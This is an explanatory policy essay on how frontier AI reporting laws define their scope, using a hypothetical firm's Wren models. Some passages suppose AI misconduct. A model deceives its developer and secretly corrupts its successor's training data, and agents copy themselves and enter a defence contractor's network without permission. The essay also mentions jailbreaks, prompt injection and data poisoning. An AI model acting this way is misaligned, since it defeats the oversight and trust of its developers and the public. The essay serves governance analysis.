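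According to the commentary *Free to Build*, in May 2026 Colorado repealed its 2024 AI law, which had put duties on both developers and deployers, and replaced it with a narrower one that focuses on deployment.

A release rule would require Larkfield to report when it starts selling Wren 2, while a use rule would make the insurer answerable for how it handles claims with the model. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) object to use rules because users can rarely detect a dangerous tendency, such as deceiving people, that a model picked up in training. They also think use rules can be more burdensome than rules for developers. They argue that a 2025 Texas bill might have required a small business to write an impact assessment before advertising a job on social media, because an algorithm decides who sees the advertisement. Neither objection applies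 to the release view, because it leaves the duties with the developer.

A different problem for the release view is that release is becoming less of a single public event. A company may give a model to a few customers under secrecy agreements. In cases involving security, the FRONTIER Act, the U.S. House bill, would let the developer send its report to the Commerce Department and delay publication until the first open release. Companies also keep changing models after launch. The bill would require a new report after a "substantial modification", meaning a significant change in how the company deploys the model that calls for a new risk assessment. Its examples are releasing the weights, letting customers fine-tune the model, and adding a feature. The department would have 180 days to write criteria for telling such changes from minor ones, so the reporting rule would depend on judgement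 as well as a release date.

### The case for a compute threshold

*Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* (Bullock et al., 2024, Institute for Law & AI) describes the advantages of training compute as a legal test. Companies can measure it, and others can verify the figure. Developers can also estimate it before training begins, so they can find out early whether the law will apply. Capabilities generally can't be measured until the model exists, which is too late for a rule about how companies develop it.

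Bullock and colleagues also compare compute with the number of weights and the size of the training data. All three tend to rise with a model's abilities, but compute is often considered the most reliable because it tracks performance most closely and is hard to manipulate. It also addresses a16z's complaint about definitions, since a law can set a compute threshold without describing how the system works.

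The 10²⁶ FLOP threshold comes from President Biden's executive order of October 2023. According to Bullock and colleagues, the most capable models of the time had used 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP or less, so a model above the threshold would be a significant step into unknown territory. The order set a much lower threshold, 10²³ FLOP, for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA.

A high compute threshold spares small firms because few can afford to train a model that exceeds it. In 2024, training a model above 10²⁶ FLOP cost more than $100 million. Representative Jay Obernolte defended the FRONTIER Act on similar grounds, saying that it "focuses oversight on the largest developers and most advanced models" (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026).

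That protection weakens as computation gets cheaper. Maldonado writes in *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, an article for the Center for Data Innovation, that Grok 3 was the first model to pass 10²⁶ FLOP, in February 2025. She cites a projection by the research group Epoch AI that about 30 notable models will be above the line by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. The revenue and spending tests in the American laws and bills would still keep the heaviest duties off small firms, but they measure the company, not the model.

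### Capability that training compute misses

Bullock and colleagues call training compute a proxy for a proxy because it stands in for capability, which stands in for risk. Compute became a weaker guide to capability in September 2024, when OpenAI released o1. The model had learned to reason at length before answering through reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. A much smaller version, o1-mini, outperformed many leading models at coding and mathematics, and Ball and Ramakrishnan think its training almost certainly used less than 10²⁶ FLOP. OpenAI had not published the figures, so Ball and Ramakrishnan rely partly on size estimates in a Microsoft research paper, which they warn could be mistaken.

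Models like o1 usually do better when they spend more computation on answering a question. This computation is called *inference compute*, and none of the thresholds counts it. Suppose Larkfield trains a small model, Wren Lite, just under the training compute threshold. Larkfield could then use a hundred times more inference compute on every question without increasing the model's training compute. It would be hard for a law to count inference compute in advance, because the amount depends on what users later ask.

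The objection about reinforcement learning is weaker than it was. Ball and Ramakrishnan use "training compute" to mean the computation before reinforcement learning starts, but the state laws, which all came after their paper, also count reinforcement learning. The objection still holds in part because some new training methods gain more capability per operation, so a fixed threshold will miss increasingly capable models as those methods improve.

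Small models can also work together, and developers already split hard tasks among separate AI agents. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether dozens or hundreds of small models running in parallel are really less dangerous than one large model. Fifty specialised models that each took 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train would have used 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP in total, twice the American threshold, but each would fall below even the lower European threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan do not measure how dangerous such a group would be, so the example shows a gap in the rule but does not yet prove a risk.

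They also describe two models that are more dangerous together than apart. One is a powerful agent that its developer has kept from learning private data on making biological weapons. The other is much weaker but has learned some of that data. A report on the powerful model alone could accurately describe it as lacking that knowledge.

### Which computation counts

Even the claim that compute is easy to measure has a weak point. Training runs often fail partway, and the developer restarts them from a saved copy. Developers try techniques that turn out not to help. They also use existing models to write training material, known as synthetic data. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask which of this computation should count towards the total. The state definitions do not mention synthetic data or repeated work. Larkfield's records for Wren Lite might look like this:

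| Computation | FLOP |
|---|---|
| Final training run, with reinforcement learning | 8.0 × 10²⁵ |
| Work repeated after failures | 1.2 × 10²⁵ |
| A technique that brought no improvement | 0.5 × 10²⁵ |
| Running Wren 2 to write synthetic data | 1.5 × 10²⁵ |
| **Total** | **11.2 × 10²⁵** |

If everything counts, Wren Lite meets the threshold of 10 × 10²⁵ and is a frontier model, but without the synthetic data its total is 9.7 × 10²⁵ and it isn't. Two states with the same statute could reach different answers, and a company has good reason to prefer the lower total. Regulators who suspected a company of favoring the lower total would have to audit its training records. This would be expensive for both sides, and Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that the gain in safety would not match the expense.

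Two of their other questions are harder. The first is whether to count the computation a model uses if it keeps learning from its work after release. Counting all of it would eventually push almost any widely used model over the threshold. The second is whether a successor model should be covered if a covered model discovers a more efficient design and the developer uses that design to train the successor below the threshold. The second case is becoming less hypothetical as AI does more of the research at AI companies.

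These disputes matter only near the threshold, though, because a model with ten times the required compute is covered under any reasonable way of counting. They therefore mostly affect smaller developers and the smaller models of large developers.

### The threshold as a first filter

Defenders of compute thresholds reply that the thresholds were never meant to measure danger. Ball and Ramakrishnan acknowledge that most supporters of SB 1047, a Californian bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, described its threshold as a rough proxy for the generation of models after GPT-4. On this argument, a simple test excludes the thousands of models that nobody needs to examine, and only the few that remain need a more demanding test. The FRONTIER Act would work this way for large developers. Once a model exceeds the compute threshold, the developer's framework would have to cover how the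 developer assesses whether the model has a capability that could pose a catastrophic risk.

This answers the complaint that a threshold catches harmless models, because a harmless model can easily pass the second test. It does not help with small dangerous models, which never reach the second test. Lawmakers need another criterion to cover those. Bullock and colleagues point out that the May 2024 version of SB 1047 also covered any model likely to perform as well as one trained with 10²⁶ FLOP in 2024. The final version dropped that alternative and added a requirement that training cost more than $100 million. The May version would have covered more models as training became more efficient, while the final version would have covered fewer as computation became cheaper.

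The European rule comes closest to using a compute threshold as a first filter. A model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP is presumed to pose systemic risk, but its developer can rebut the presumption by showing that it is less capable than the most advanced models. The AI Office can also designate models below the threshold. FIN 46 used a similar rebuttable presumption for entities with little equity. The American state laws allow neither rebuttal nor designation.

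Regulators can also change the threshold if the law lets them. The European Commission can change its threshold to reflect more efficient algorithms and hardware. Hawley and Blumenthal's bill would let the Secretary of Energy propose a new definition, but Congress would have to approve it. The FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Department raise the threshold but not lower it, even though the department would have to consider more efficient algorithms, which are usually a reason to lower it.

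American export controls from the 1990s show the danger of updating a threshold too slowly or measuring the wrong thing. They defined a supercomputer by how many millions of operations it could theoretically perform each second. Ordinary computers soon passed the limit, and the Clinton administration had to revise it repeatedly. Eventually the measure itself became obsolete, and Bullock and colleagues write that the controls were "ineffective at best" for several years.

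Maldonado would replace the compute threshold with a definition based on dangerous capabilities, which the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation would keep up to date. That would cover a small but dangerous model. But a developer would not know whether the law applied until after training. The worse problem, according to Ball and Ramakrishnan, is that developers would have a reason not to look for dangerous capabilities if finding one brought a model under the law. A company can't escape a compute threshold by running fewer tests, so adding a capability test to the threshold looks better than replacing it.

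### Claude Fable 5 and the limits of counting models

Both views assume that a product corresponds to one model, but Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, released on 9 June 2026, uses two models to answer requests. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* explains that separate AI systems called classifiers check the requests. When they detect one related to cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or copying the model's abilities by distillation, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. Anthropic told users whenever this happened, and reported that it affected fewer than 5% of sessions on average. Most requests about biology or chemistry went to the weaker model.

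Anthropic also used one model for more than one product. Claude Mythos 5 is the same underlying model as Fable 5, but without the cybersecurity safeguards, and the company offered it only to selected defenders of important software. Anthropic planned another version for biology researchers, without the biology and chemistry safeguards but with the cybersecurity ones. All three have the same training compute.

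Mythos 5 and Fable 5 pose different levels of risk. Anthropic described Mythos 5 as having the strongest cybersecurity abilities of any model in the world. Fable 5 made no progress on offensive cyber tasks in tests where the classifiers blocked requests outright, although nobody in those tests tried to get around the safeguards. A report on the underlying model would therefore overstate what an ordinary customer could do with Fable 5. Readers who saw only a report on Fable 5 would greatly underestimate what the model could do.

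For some questions the model is still the right thing to report on. Anthropic tested Mythos 5 for deception and cooperation with misuse, and expected similar results for Fable 5 because the two share a model. Anyone who stole the weights would get the model's full abilities without the classifiers. Safeguards can also fail while a product is in normal use. In a brief test, the UK's AI Security Institute made some progress towards a *universal jailbreak*, a method that would get past the safeguards on many different requests.

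The safeguards also changed while the model stayed the same. The day after the launch, Goldman (2026) reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that Anthropic had secretly limited the model's usefulness for AI research and had now reversed that policy. Anthropic later suspended and then restored access to both products. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* explains that a new classifier flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding. A count of models would miss all these changes, and a release rule would catch them only if each one counted as a substantial modification.

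European law treats a model as one component of a system and sets different duties for each, but Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* notes that the Act defines a "serious incident" only in terms of systems. To judge how dangerous Fable 5 was, a regulator would need to know about the shared model, the classifiers, the weaker model behind them, and who could use the version without safeguards.

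### What each view covers at Larkfield

The table assumes that Wren 2 and Wren 3 are both above the compute threshold, and applies each view on its own.

| System | Release view | Model view |
|---|---|---|
| Wren 2, on sale | Included from its launch | Included from the start of training |
| Wren 3, used by staff | Omitted | Included |
| Larkfield Bio's copy of Wren 3 | Included if a transfer to a sister company is a release | Included as part of Wren 3, with no separate report |
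| The insurer's version of Wren 2 | Omitted unless the insurer releases it | Depends on whether it is a new model and whose compute counts |
| Forty agents working on Larkfield's code | Omitted | Included only through Wren 3 |

The release view omits most of what happens inside Larkfield, including its most powerful model. The model view includes Wren 3 from the beginning, but a report on the model would not have to mention that Larkfield Bio has a copy or that forty agents can change the company's code. If Larkfield moved those agents to Wren Lite, the release view would still omit them. Whether the model view included them would depend on how the state counted the synthetic data.

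## Views that tie reporting to the company or to control

Rules based on products are a poor fit for Larkfield's forty agents and its sister company's copy of Wren 3. Two other views start from whoever is in charge. Under the *company view*, any developer above a certain size reports on its frontier AI work as a whole. Under the *control view*, whoever can direct a system reports on it, even if somebody else trained or owns it. Ball and Ramakrishnan have worked out the company view in some detail. The control view closely resembles ideas in European writing on liability for accidents, but it does not seem to have appeared as a reporting rule.

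### Why regulate the developer

Ball and Ramakrishnan think frontier AI is much more like banking than drug development. American law regulates medicines product by product. Developing a drug takes years, and a pill rarely becomes more dangerous after it leaves the factory because of something its maker does. Much financial regulation applies to the institution instead, because a failure in a bank's processes can make a safe product risky overnight. A widely used AI model needs constant monitoring, since attackers keep looking for ways to get past its safeguards, hide instructions in web pages it reads, or plant harmful material in its training data.

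Some of the risks they describe do not come from any particular model. A developer might guard a valuable algorithm so carelessly that a foreign government steals it and trains powerful models of its own. The developer might also hire a saboteur, or quietly abolish its internal safeguards against sabotage. Larkfield could publish a full and accurate report on Wren 3 without mentioning any of this. The frameworks that the state laws require address some of these risks because they cover the security of unreleased weights, but that coverage does not include an algorithm that makes training cheaper.

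Failures can also spread. If Wren 3 tends to deceive its developer, and agents running on it write the code that trains its successor, the successor may have the same fault or a worse one. Ball and Ramakrishnan give similar examples, such as a misaligned model that monitors its developer's security. They argue that safety often depends on the systems and procedures around a model, most of which belong to the developer.

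### A trigger based on spending

Ball and Ramakrishnan offer sample wording for a statute that would cover a company that spent more than $1 billion on certain AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. Only work on advanced models counts, and these must be trained on large and varied data and be expected to handle a wide range of intellectual tasks about as well as a typical person or better. A legislature could choose another sum, count only spending on computation, or combine the spending test with a compute threshold.

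Setting the trigger high leaves out start-ups and lets a regulator with few technical staff concentrate on a handful of companies. Ball and Ramakrishnan estimate that five to ten companies are at the American frontier. They expect the trigger to need fewer updates than a compute threshold, because the leading companies change more slowly than their models.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) objects that company thresholds can cover huge firms from other industries that are only exploring AI. This is a serious problem for a test based on revenue alone. A supermarket chain with $50 billion in sales that spent $20 million on a chatbot would exceed any likely threshold. The objection applies much less to a trigger that counts only AI research. The state laws avoid the problem by applying their revenue test only to frontier developers.

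Counting only AI research spending is hard because some costs are shared with other parts of the business. Suppose Larkfield spends $850 million on researchers and training runs, and another $400 million on a data centre that serves both its customers and its researchers. The law applies if Larkfield assigns half of the data centre's cost to research, for a total of $1.05 billion, but not if it assigns a third, for a total of about $983 million. There would be disputes over which spending to count, much like those over which computation to count, although again only for companies near the line.

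A spending trigger can also stop applying too early. If Larkfield cut its research budget to $300 million and kept it there, it would no longer be covered a year later, even with Wren 3 still on its servers and in daily use. A law could close that gap by also covering any company that has trained a model above the compute threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan discuss a hybrid of this kind, in which one large model brings a company under rules that then apply to all its risky activities. California's law, which followed a few months later, partly resembles this hybrid. The FRONTIER Act would add a spending test, set at about a third of Ball and Ramakrishnan's yearly rate.

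Ball and Ramakrishnan worry more that their trigger might cover too little. If dangerous abilities spread to cheap models, many of the developers responsible will spend far less than $1 billion. They admit they don't have a very good answer for those developers. They still think society would need special rules for the largest companies, because the most advanced systems would pose risks that others did not.

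### Reports that do not depend on counting models

Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest that a company above the threshold might have to report at regular intervals whether it had found major new capabilities or dangerous new tendencies in any model or system it was "training, storing, or deploying", and what tests and precautions it had used. Between reports, it would disclose any major decision likely to substantially increase capability or the risk of severe harm.

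Regular disclosure avoids a difficulty in any law that requires a report on each new model. Developers make models by fine-tuning and combining earlier ones and by adding software to them. If every small change counts as a new model, the company has to file reports constantly, but a looser definition may miss an important change. With regular disclosure, Larkfield would have to disclose the same things about its next system whether it called it Wren 3.1, Wren 4 or just an update. Ball and Ramakrishnan would treat *model specs*, documents that set out how a model should behave, similarly. A developer could write one spec for all its public models or a separate one for each, so long as an up-to-date spec covered every model.

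Someone must still decide whether a gain is "substantial" enough to disclose between regular reports, a judgement similar to deciding whether a modification is substantial under the FRONTIER Act. But a mistake matters less, because if Larkfield wrongly treats a change as minor, it must still describe any major new capability in its next regular report. Under a rule tied to new models, it might never have to. How long disclosure is delayed depends on the reporting interval, which Ball and Ramakrishnan do not specify.

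The words "training, storing, or deploying" would settle most of Larkfield's hard cases. Larkfield stores Wren 3, and it is deploying the forty agents in the ordinary sense of putting them to work. If the insurer's version of Wren 2 runs on Larkfield's servers, Larkfield stores that too. The copy at Larkfield Bio is harder to classify, because only Larkfield Bio holds and uses it. Ball and Ramakrishnan say that regulation might sometimes apply to a closely related group of companies, which could include both Larkfield and Larkfield Bio, but their sample wording mentions only an individual or entity.

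Other writers would also regulate the whole developer but rely less on written reports. *Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies* argues for supervisors who assess a company continuously, backed by the threat of punishment. An article in Lawfare describes a self-regulatory organisation, an industry body whose rules would legally bind every frontier developer, and reports that the executive branch is considering one. Companies could appeal against its decisions to a government supervisor and then to a federal court. Both schemes would still need to define the companies they cover, but they would have less need for a list of systems, because a supervisor who can ask about anything at a company does not have to know in advance which systems it has.

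### Splitting the company

The obvious way round a spending threshold is to divide the spending. Suppose Larkfield spends $1.2 billion a year on research, and its parent moves half the researchers into a new company. Each company then spends $600 million, and neither is covered. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that other fields of American law already have ways of dealing with this, and they name four:

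- *Veil piercing*, from company law. A court disregards a company's separate legal existence and makes its owners answer for its debts, usually because they ran it as an extension of themselves or used it for fraud.
- *Substantive consolidation*, from bankruptcy law. A court pools the assets and debts of related companies and treats their creditors as creditors of a single company.
- The *integrated-enterprise test*, from labour law. Officials treat nominally separate firms as one employer after looking at how far they share operations, management, control of labour relations and ownership.
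- *Common-control tests*, from banking law. A company controls a bank if it holds at least 25% of any class of the bank's voting shares or can choose most of its directors. The Federal Reserve can also find that it has a controlling influence over the bank's management.

Veil piercing and substantive consolidation look the least useful here. Courts use them sparingly, and mostly after someone has gone unpaid. In two of the cases that Ball and Ramakrishnan cite, the court refused to apply them. The defendant in *Walkovszky v. Carlton* (1966) had split his taxis among ten companies with two cabs each, and New York's highest court held that the claims as first pleaded did not make him personally liable for an accident. In *Owens Corning* (2005), a federal appeals court refused to pool the assets and debts of a group's companies because the banks had lent money on the understanding that the companies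 were separate.

The labour and banking tests fit better, since agencies use them to decide which companies a rule covers. In the 1965 labour case that Ball and Ramakrishnan cite, the Supreme Court had to consider whether to add up the receipts of several radio stations to see if they met the size threshold for the federal labour board to take the case.

None of these doctrines would automatically apply to an AI law. The legislature would have to write one in, as the states did when they counted affiliates' revenue. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that bad-faith splits would be easy to spot among so few companies. That seems right for a company that suddenly divides its research budget in two, but it is less clear for Larkfield Bio, which the parent may have set up for ordinary tax, investment or management reasons.

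A common-control test would place Larkfield and Larkfield Bio in the same group regardless of the parent's reasons, but it would not show which company can switch off the copy of Wren 3.

### A control test for AI

The Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies, appointed by the European Commission, proposed a two-part test for who should pay when AI equipment, such as a self-driving car or a delivery robot, injures somebody. Its report, *Liability for Artificial Intelligence and other emerging digital technologies* (2019), replaces the traditional ideas of owner, user and keeper with the *operator*, meaning the person who both controls the risk of running the technology and benefits from it.

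Sometimes two parties fit that description. In the group's example, the owner of a self-driving car decides where and when it travels, while a company keeps updating its software and maps. The group would hold liable whichever has more control over the risk. It did not want to decide by who benefits more, because benefit is often very hard to quantify. It also observed that the more autonomous a system is, the less anyone controls the details of its operation, so the party that updates the software may have more influence than the person who switches the system on.

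The European Parliament's *Civil liability regime for artificial intelligence* (2020) took up the idea but would have made all operators liable to the victim and let them divide the cost among themselves by degree of control. Bertolini (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Civil Liability*, a study for the same Parliament, keeps control and benefit as the test but proposes a single operator for each system. Under the 2020 wording, a car's manufacturer, its mechanic, the network provider and the provider of a connected road might all be operators, and a victim would have to find out which of their risks had caused the crash. None of these proposals has become law. The Commission proposed a different directive on AI liability and later withdrew it, according to Inside Privacy's *European Parliament Study Recommends Strict Liability Regime for High-Risk AI Systems*.

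Recent work on AI agents comes close to the control half of the test. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) warns that software providers have sometimes shifted risk management onto users, which works badly when users lack practical control. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) proposes that an institution draw up a "responsibility map" before using an AI system that carries out research. The map would list who may authorise each class of experiment, who monitors the work, who can suspend the system and who reports incidents.

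These works are about liability, or about responsibility in general, and do not settle which systems a developer must report on. The test below carries over to that question the two conditions of the 2009 American accounting rule, power and a significant stake. It is a construction for comparison with the other views, and none of the writers discussed here has proposed it. A party would have to report on a system if it

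- can direct the activities that most affect the system's risk, which are changing its weights, granting it permissions and tools, setting its safeguards and shutting it down; and
- stands to gain or lose significantly from what the system does.

To apply this to Larkfield, suppose also that Larkfield Bio runs its copy of Wren 3 without outside help, under a licence that lets Larkfield order it to stop after a serious breach. The insurer's version of Wren 2 runs on Larkfield's servers, and the insurer has connected it to its claims database.

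| Power | Wren 3 and the forty agents | Larkfield Bio's copy | The insurer's version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change the weights | Larkfield | Larkfield Bio | Larkfield, and the insurer by fine-tuning |
| Grant permissions and tools | Larkfield | Larkfield Bio | The insurer |
| Set the safeguards | Larkfield | Larkfield Bio | Mostly Larkfield |
| Shut it down | Larkfield | Larkfield Bio, or Larkfield after a breach | Either |

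Larkfield has to report on the agents, even though it has not released Wren 3 and one agent started the rest. Responsibility for the copy passes to Larkfield Bio, which has no duties under the state laws. The test is inconclusive for the insurer's version.

### Where the accounting analogy breaks down

In accounting, exposure to losses is a useful clue to power, as Enron's guarantee of Chewco's loan was. With AI, most of the loss may fall on people who have no connection with the system at all. Suppose that Larkfield Bio has $200 million of assets and no insurance, and that its copy of Wren 3 has a 1% chance each year of causing a disaster that costs $5 billion:

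- expected harm: 1% × $5 billion = $50 million a year
- the most that Larkfield Bio can expect to lose: 1% × $200 million = $2 million a year

Larkfield Bio bears at most 4% of the expected harm, and outsiders bear nearly all the rest. If a regulator looked for whoever absorbs most of the losses, as accountants did under FIN 46, it would find that the public does.

Gains are a better guide than losses, since Larkfield Bio keeps whatever the copy earns. But gains are hard to measure, as the Expert Group found, especially for internal use. Wren 3 speeds up Larkfield's research, but no invoice records the value of that benefit.

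Accountants settle on at most one company by asking who directs the activity that matters most, but an AI system can have several responsible parties because the activity that matters most depends on the danger. Storage of the weights matters most if the danger is theft, safeguards if it is misuse by customers, and permissions if it is an agent damaging a database. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) point out in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* that developers know their models' limitations but not how customers will use them, while users know their own plans but may not know about flaws the developer has found. They would divide responsibility according to each party's contribution, knowledge, control and ability to prevent harm, with the regulated user still primarily responsible.

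In accounting, no company consolidates an entity when power over it is shared. Applying that rule literally to AI reporting would be harmful. If Larkfield and an unrelated partner each had to approve any change to a model's safeguards and permissions, the rule could leave neither company reporting on the model, even though both had thought it dangerous enough to need joint approval.

Accountants limit consolidation to one company partly because double counting makes accounts wrong. If two unrelated companies both include the same $100 million debt, a reader who adds up their accounts will count $200 million. Two reports about one AI system do not mislead readers in that way. Larkfield might describe how Wren 2 behaved in testing, while the insurer might describe what its version did with the claims files. An agency would learn more from both reports than from either alone. Duplicates still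 take time to write and read, and they could inflate a count of incidents. A shared reference number for each system and each incident would solve most of these problems.

Bertolini's reasons for preferring a single operator are weaker for reporting than for compensation. Bertolini points out that if several parties might have to pay for the same accident, each will insure against all of it, which multiplies the cost. But a second report costs far less than a second insurance policy, and a company can describe a failure without first proving who caused it. A single point of contact is still valuable, because otherwise each party may leave the report to the others.

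Purely protective rights, which accountants do not count as power, may matter a great deal for safety. An example is Larkfield's right to stop Larkfield Bio after a breach. This right gives Larkfield no say in how the copy is run day to day, but in an emergency it may be the quickest way for anyone outside Larkfield Bio to have the copy shut down, so an agency would want to know about it.

Finally, an AI system may have no clear boundaries, unlike a special-purpose entity, which has founding documents and a legal existence. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, imagine a user who lets an AI agent improve a slow internet connection. The agent makes seventeen copies of itself and works with agents built on other companies' models, and together they use a defence contractor's network without permission. By the time investigators arrive, some of the agents no longer exist,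 and nobody can establish which one approved the connection. Arbel and colleagues want the law to tie each action to the humans most able to control it. They propose a new kind of company that AIs would run and identifiable humans would own, with a digital certificate attached to everything it does. This would make actions traceable, but it again relies on ownership, and an owner is not always the person who can intervene in time.

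### A version for reporting

An altered test could stop requiring exposure to losses and let more than one party report. In accounting, the condition about gains and losses helps separate those who direct an entity for themselves from those who direct it for others, such as fund managers on ordinary fees. A reporting rule could make that distinction directly by covering anyone who holds one of the four powers for themselves. If an outside tester switched off Wren 3's safeguards on Larkfield's instructions, Larkfield would have to report and the tester would not. A large financial interest would still be a reason to check whether a company has more power than its contracts suggest.

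One party would take the lead for each system. The simplest default is the developer that trained the model, because it is easy to identify and has the test results. The Expert Group similarly suggested that, for highly automated cars, the law could name the provider that runs the system and enters the car in the national registry. Larkfield could pass the lead to Larkfield Bio only if Larkfield Bio accepted it in a filing with the agency. The filing would list who holds each power, much like the responsibility map in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, and would record Larkfield's right to stop the copy.

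The rule would also have to cover a system that has escaped everyone's control. Read literally, a control test would assign that system to nobody, just when a report is most urgent. Whoever was last able to direct the system should therefore keep the duty to report until another party takes control of the system, even if they can no longer shut it down.

Without a size limit, however, the altered test would cover far too many people, because anyone who connects an agent to their email has granted it a permission. A spending or compute threshold, borrowed from the company view, could determine which parties file with the agency. A smaller party would only have to tell the lead reporter about serious incidents and changes to the system's powers. Larkfield would then file the main report on the insurer's version of Wren 2, and the insurer would have to tell Larkfield if it let that version pay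 claims without a person's approval.

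## Internal use: when testing becomes deployment

Larkfield trained Wren 3, runs it and can shut it down, so it is clearly Larkfield's model under both the company view and the control view. It is less clear whether a model that only its developer uses should count at all and, if so, from what moment. Larkfield never launched Wren 3. Its engineers first gave the model test questions, then let a few colleagues try it and connected it to the company's code, and now several hundred people rely on it.

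### What makes internal use different

Companies often give their own staff a less restricted model than the one they sell. Kwon and Casper describe *helpful-only* versions, which comply with any request and so suit researchers who need to see what a model can do. An internal model may also have permissions that no customer would get, such as reading private code, starting training runs or directing other AI systems.

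*Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) describes two main threats. The model may misbehave on its own, or an employee may misuse or steal it. Either could damage the company's research. If Wren 3 secretly corrupted the data for training its successor, customers would eventually be using a model with a fault that began inside Larkfield.

The argument for exempting internal use from disclosure and oversight is that a company knows its own staff and controls their computers, which is why it accepts weaker safeguards there. This argument addresses the risk of misuse by strangers well, but is much weaker when the fault is in the model itself. A faulty model with access to the company's code can do more damage than one that only answers customers' questions.

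### Three gaps in four frameworks

Kwon and Casper compared the EU's AI Act and its Code of Practice, California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act, and the Hawley-Blumenthal bill. They found three gaps, which appear to some degree in all four.

In the state laws, uncertainty about scope comes mainly from the phrase "use it extensively internally". Kwon and Casper point out that the laws don't specify whether "extensively" refers to how long staff use a model, how much they use it, how many other systems it connects to, or how far the company relies on its output. Larkfield could therefore delay its review of Wren 3's risks by deciding that use by several hundred engineers is not extensive. But the confidential summaries of internal-use risk have no such condition, so the vague wording affects when Larkfield reviews Wren 3 more than whether officials learn about it.

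Another gap is that the rules are written for a stable product, while internal systems change all the time. Suppose Larkfield assesses Wren 3 in January, then fine-tunes it on company code every day in February and connects it to new tools. By March it may be considerably more capable, even though Larkfield could reasonably call each change minor. California and New York would require a summary every three months. The European Code requires a new assessment when capabilities change materially, for instance through new tools or more inference compute, but the developer decides which changes are material.

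Regulators still cannot see what they are supposed to oversee. Under the Hawley-Blumenthal bill, the Department of Energy could demand a developer's code and weights, but it would first have to know which developer to ask. New York's register will list the large developers but not their internal systems. The confidential summaries contain a company's conclusions but not the test results behind them, and neither California nor New York provides for an independent check of the summaries. Illinois, which Kwon and Casper did not cover, will require audits from 2028.

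### Does European law cover a company's own use?

The AI Act has no provision that clearly includes or excludes internal use. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the AI Act*, argues that the Act does cover most of it. The argument has four steps:

1. The Act applies to anyone who puts an AI system into service in the EU.
2. Article 3(11) defines putting into service to include supplying a system "for own use in the Union", which would cover a developer that supplies a system to its own staff there.
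3. For general-purpose models, the Act mentions only placing on the market. But under Recital 97, part of the Act's preamble, a model "should be considered to be placed on the market" once its provider builds it into a system and puts that system into service.
4. Staff can do little with bare weights. To be useful, Wren 3 needs an interface, tools and permissions, and these make it part of a system. Nearly all internal use therefore brings the model within the Act.

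Two exceptions limit the Act's coverage of internal use. One of them, Article 2(8), excludes research, testing and development before a system goes into service. On Pistillo's reading, it also sets when the Act begins to apply. The Act therefore does not cover Larkfield's tests of Wren 3, but it applies from the first real work that the company's European staff do with the model.

Article 2(6) exempts systems and models built and used "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". Recital 25 separates this from research aimed at products. The Act defines neither kind of research, so Pistillo borrows a comparison from EU chemicals law based on the scale and purpose of the work. A small model that researchers give a flaw in order to study it would probably be exempt, but a system that makes training the next product more efficient would not be. Most of Wren 3's work is of the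 second kind.

The weakest point of the argument is in Recital 97 itself, which also excludes a model that serves "purely internal processes" and is not needed to supply customers or other outsiders, as long as nobody's rights are affected. Pistillo quotes this in a footnote. Larkfield could argue that its customers buy Wren 2 and would get the same service if Wren 3 did not exist. A regulator could reply that Wren 3 now writes the code that keeps Wren 2 running. The answer would depend on how much of that code Wren 3 writes, which Larkfield has on record.

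Under EU case law, a recital can help interpret an article but cannot override it, as Pistillo notes in rejecting a broad reading of another recital. This matters because both the step that brings models into the Act and the exception for internal processes depend on Recital 97. If a court set both aside, only the article would remain, and for models it mentions only placing on the market. Pistillo answers that the Act would then cover a company's weaker specialised systems but not its most powerful general ones, which would be a strange result. The European Commission's guidelines also support covering internal use, because they list a model "used for internal processes" among their examples of placing on the market.

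Larkfield could also try to avoid the Act by limiting Wren 3 to its American offices. The Act covers foreign companies when people in the EU use a system's output, so sending Wren 3's research results to a European colleague might be enough for it to apply, though this is uncertain. The line between science and product research is also unclear. Pure science can be done on an enormous scale, as at the Large Hadron Collider, and a general discovery about training may end up in the next product.

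Even if the Act applies to internal use, the AI Office might not learn much. Kwon and Casper expect it to receive mainly the company's general safety framework for internal systems, because the detailed report on a model isn't due until the model goes on the market. That does not fit well with Recital 97, because if internal use counts as placing a model on the market, it should also make the detailed report due. Apollo Research's *Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* (2025), a summary of Pistillo's analysis, calls the whole matter an open question.

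### Three definitions and one helpful-only model

Researchers who want companies to report on internal use disagree on how to define it. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) defines internal deployment as making a system available "exclusively for the developing organization", and covers only highly advanced systems with broad abilities.

*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) covers any model that a developer uses for *privileged tasks*, meaning work that materially shapes its AI research, development or infrastructure. These tasks include writing training code, generating training data, evaluating other models and doing safety research. The paper rejects limiting the definition to models used exclusively inside the company, arguing that for most purposes it does not matter whether customers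 can use the same model. For example, an agent that rewrites the company's training software needs the same supervision before and after its public launch.

Delaney and colleagues count a system as in scope if it poses a higher risk than any system the developer has released to the public. The risk might be higher because the system is more capable, has fewer safeguards, or was trained in a new way that makes its aims harder to check. Minor changes, such as one extra tool or a new set of instructions, do not bring a system into scope by themselves.

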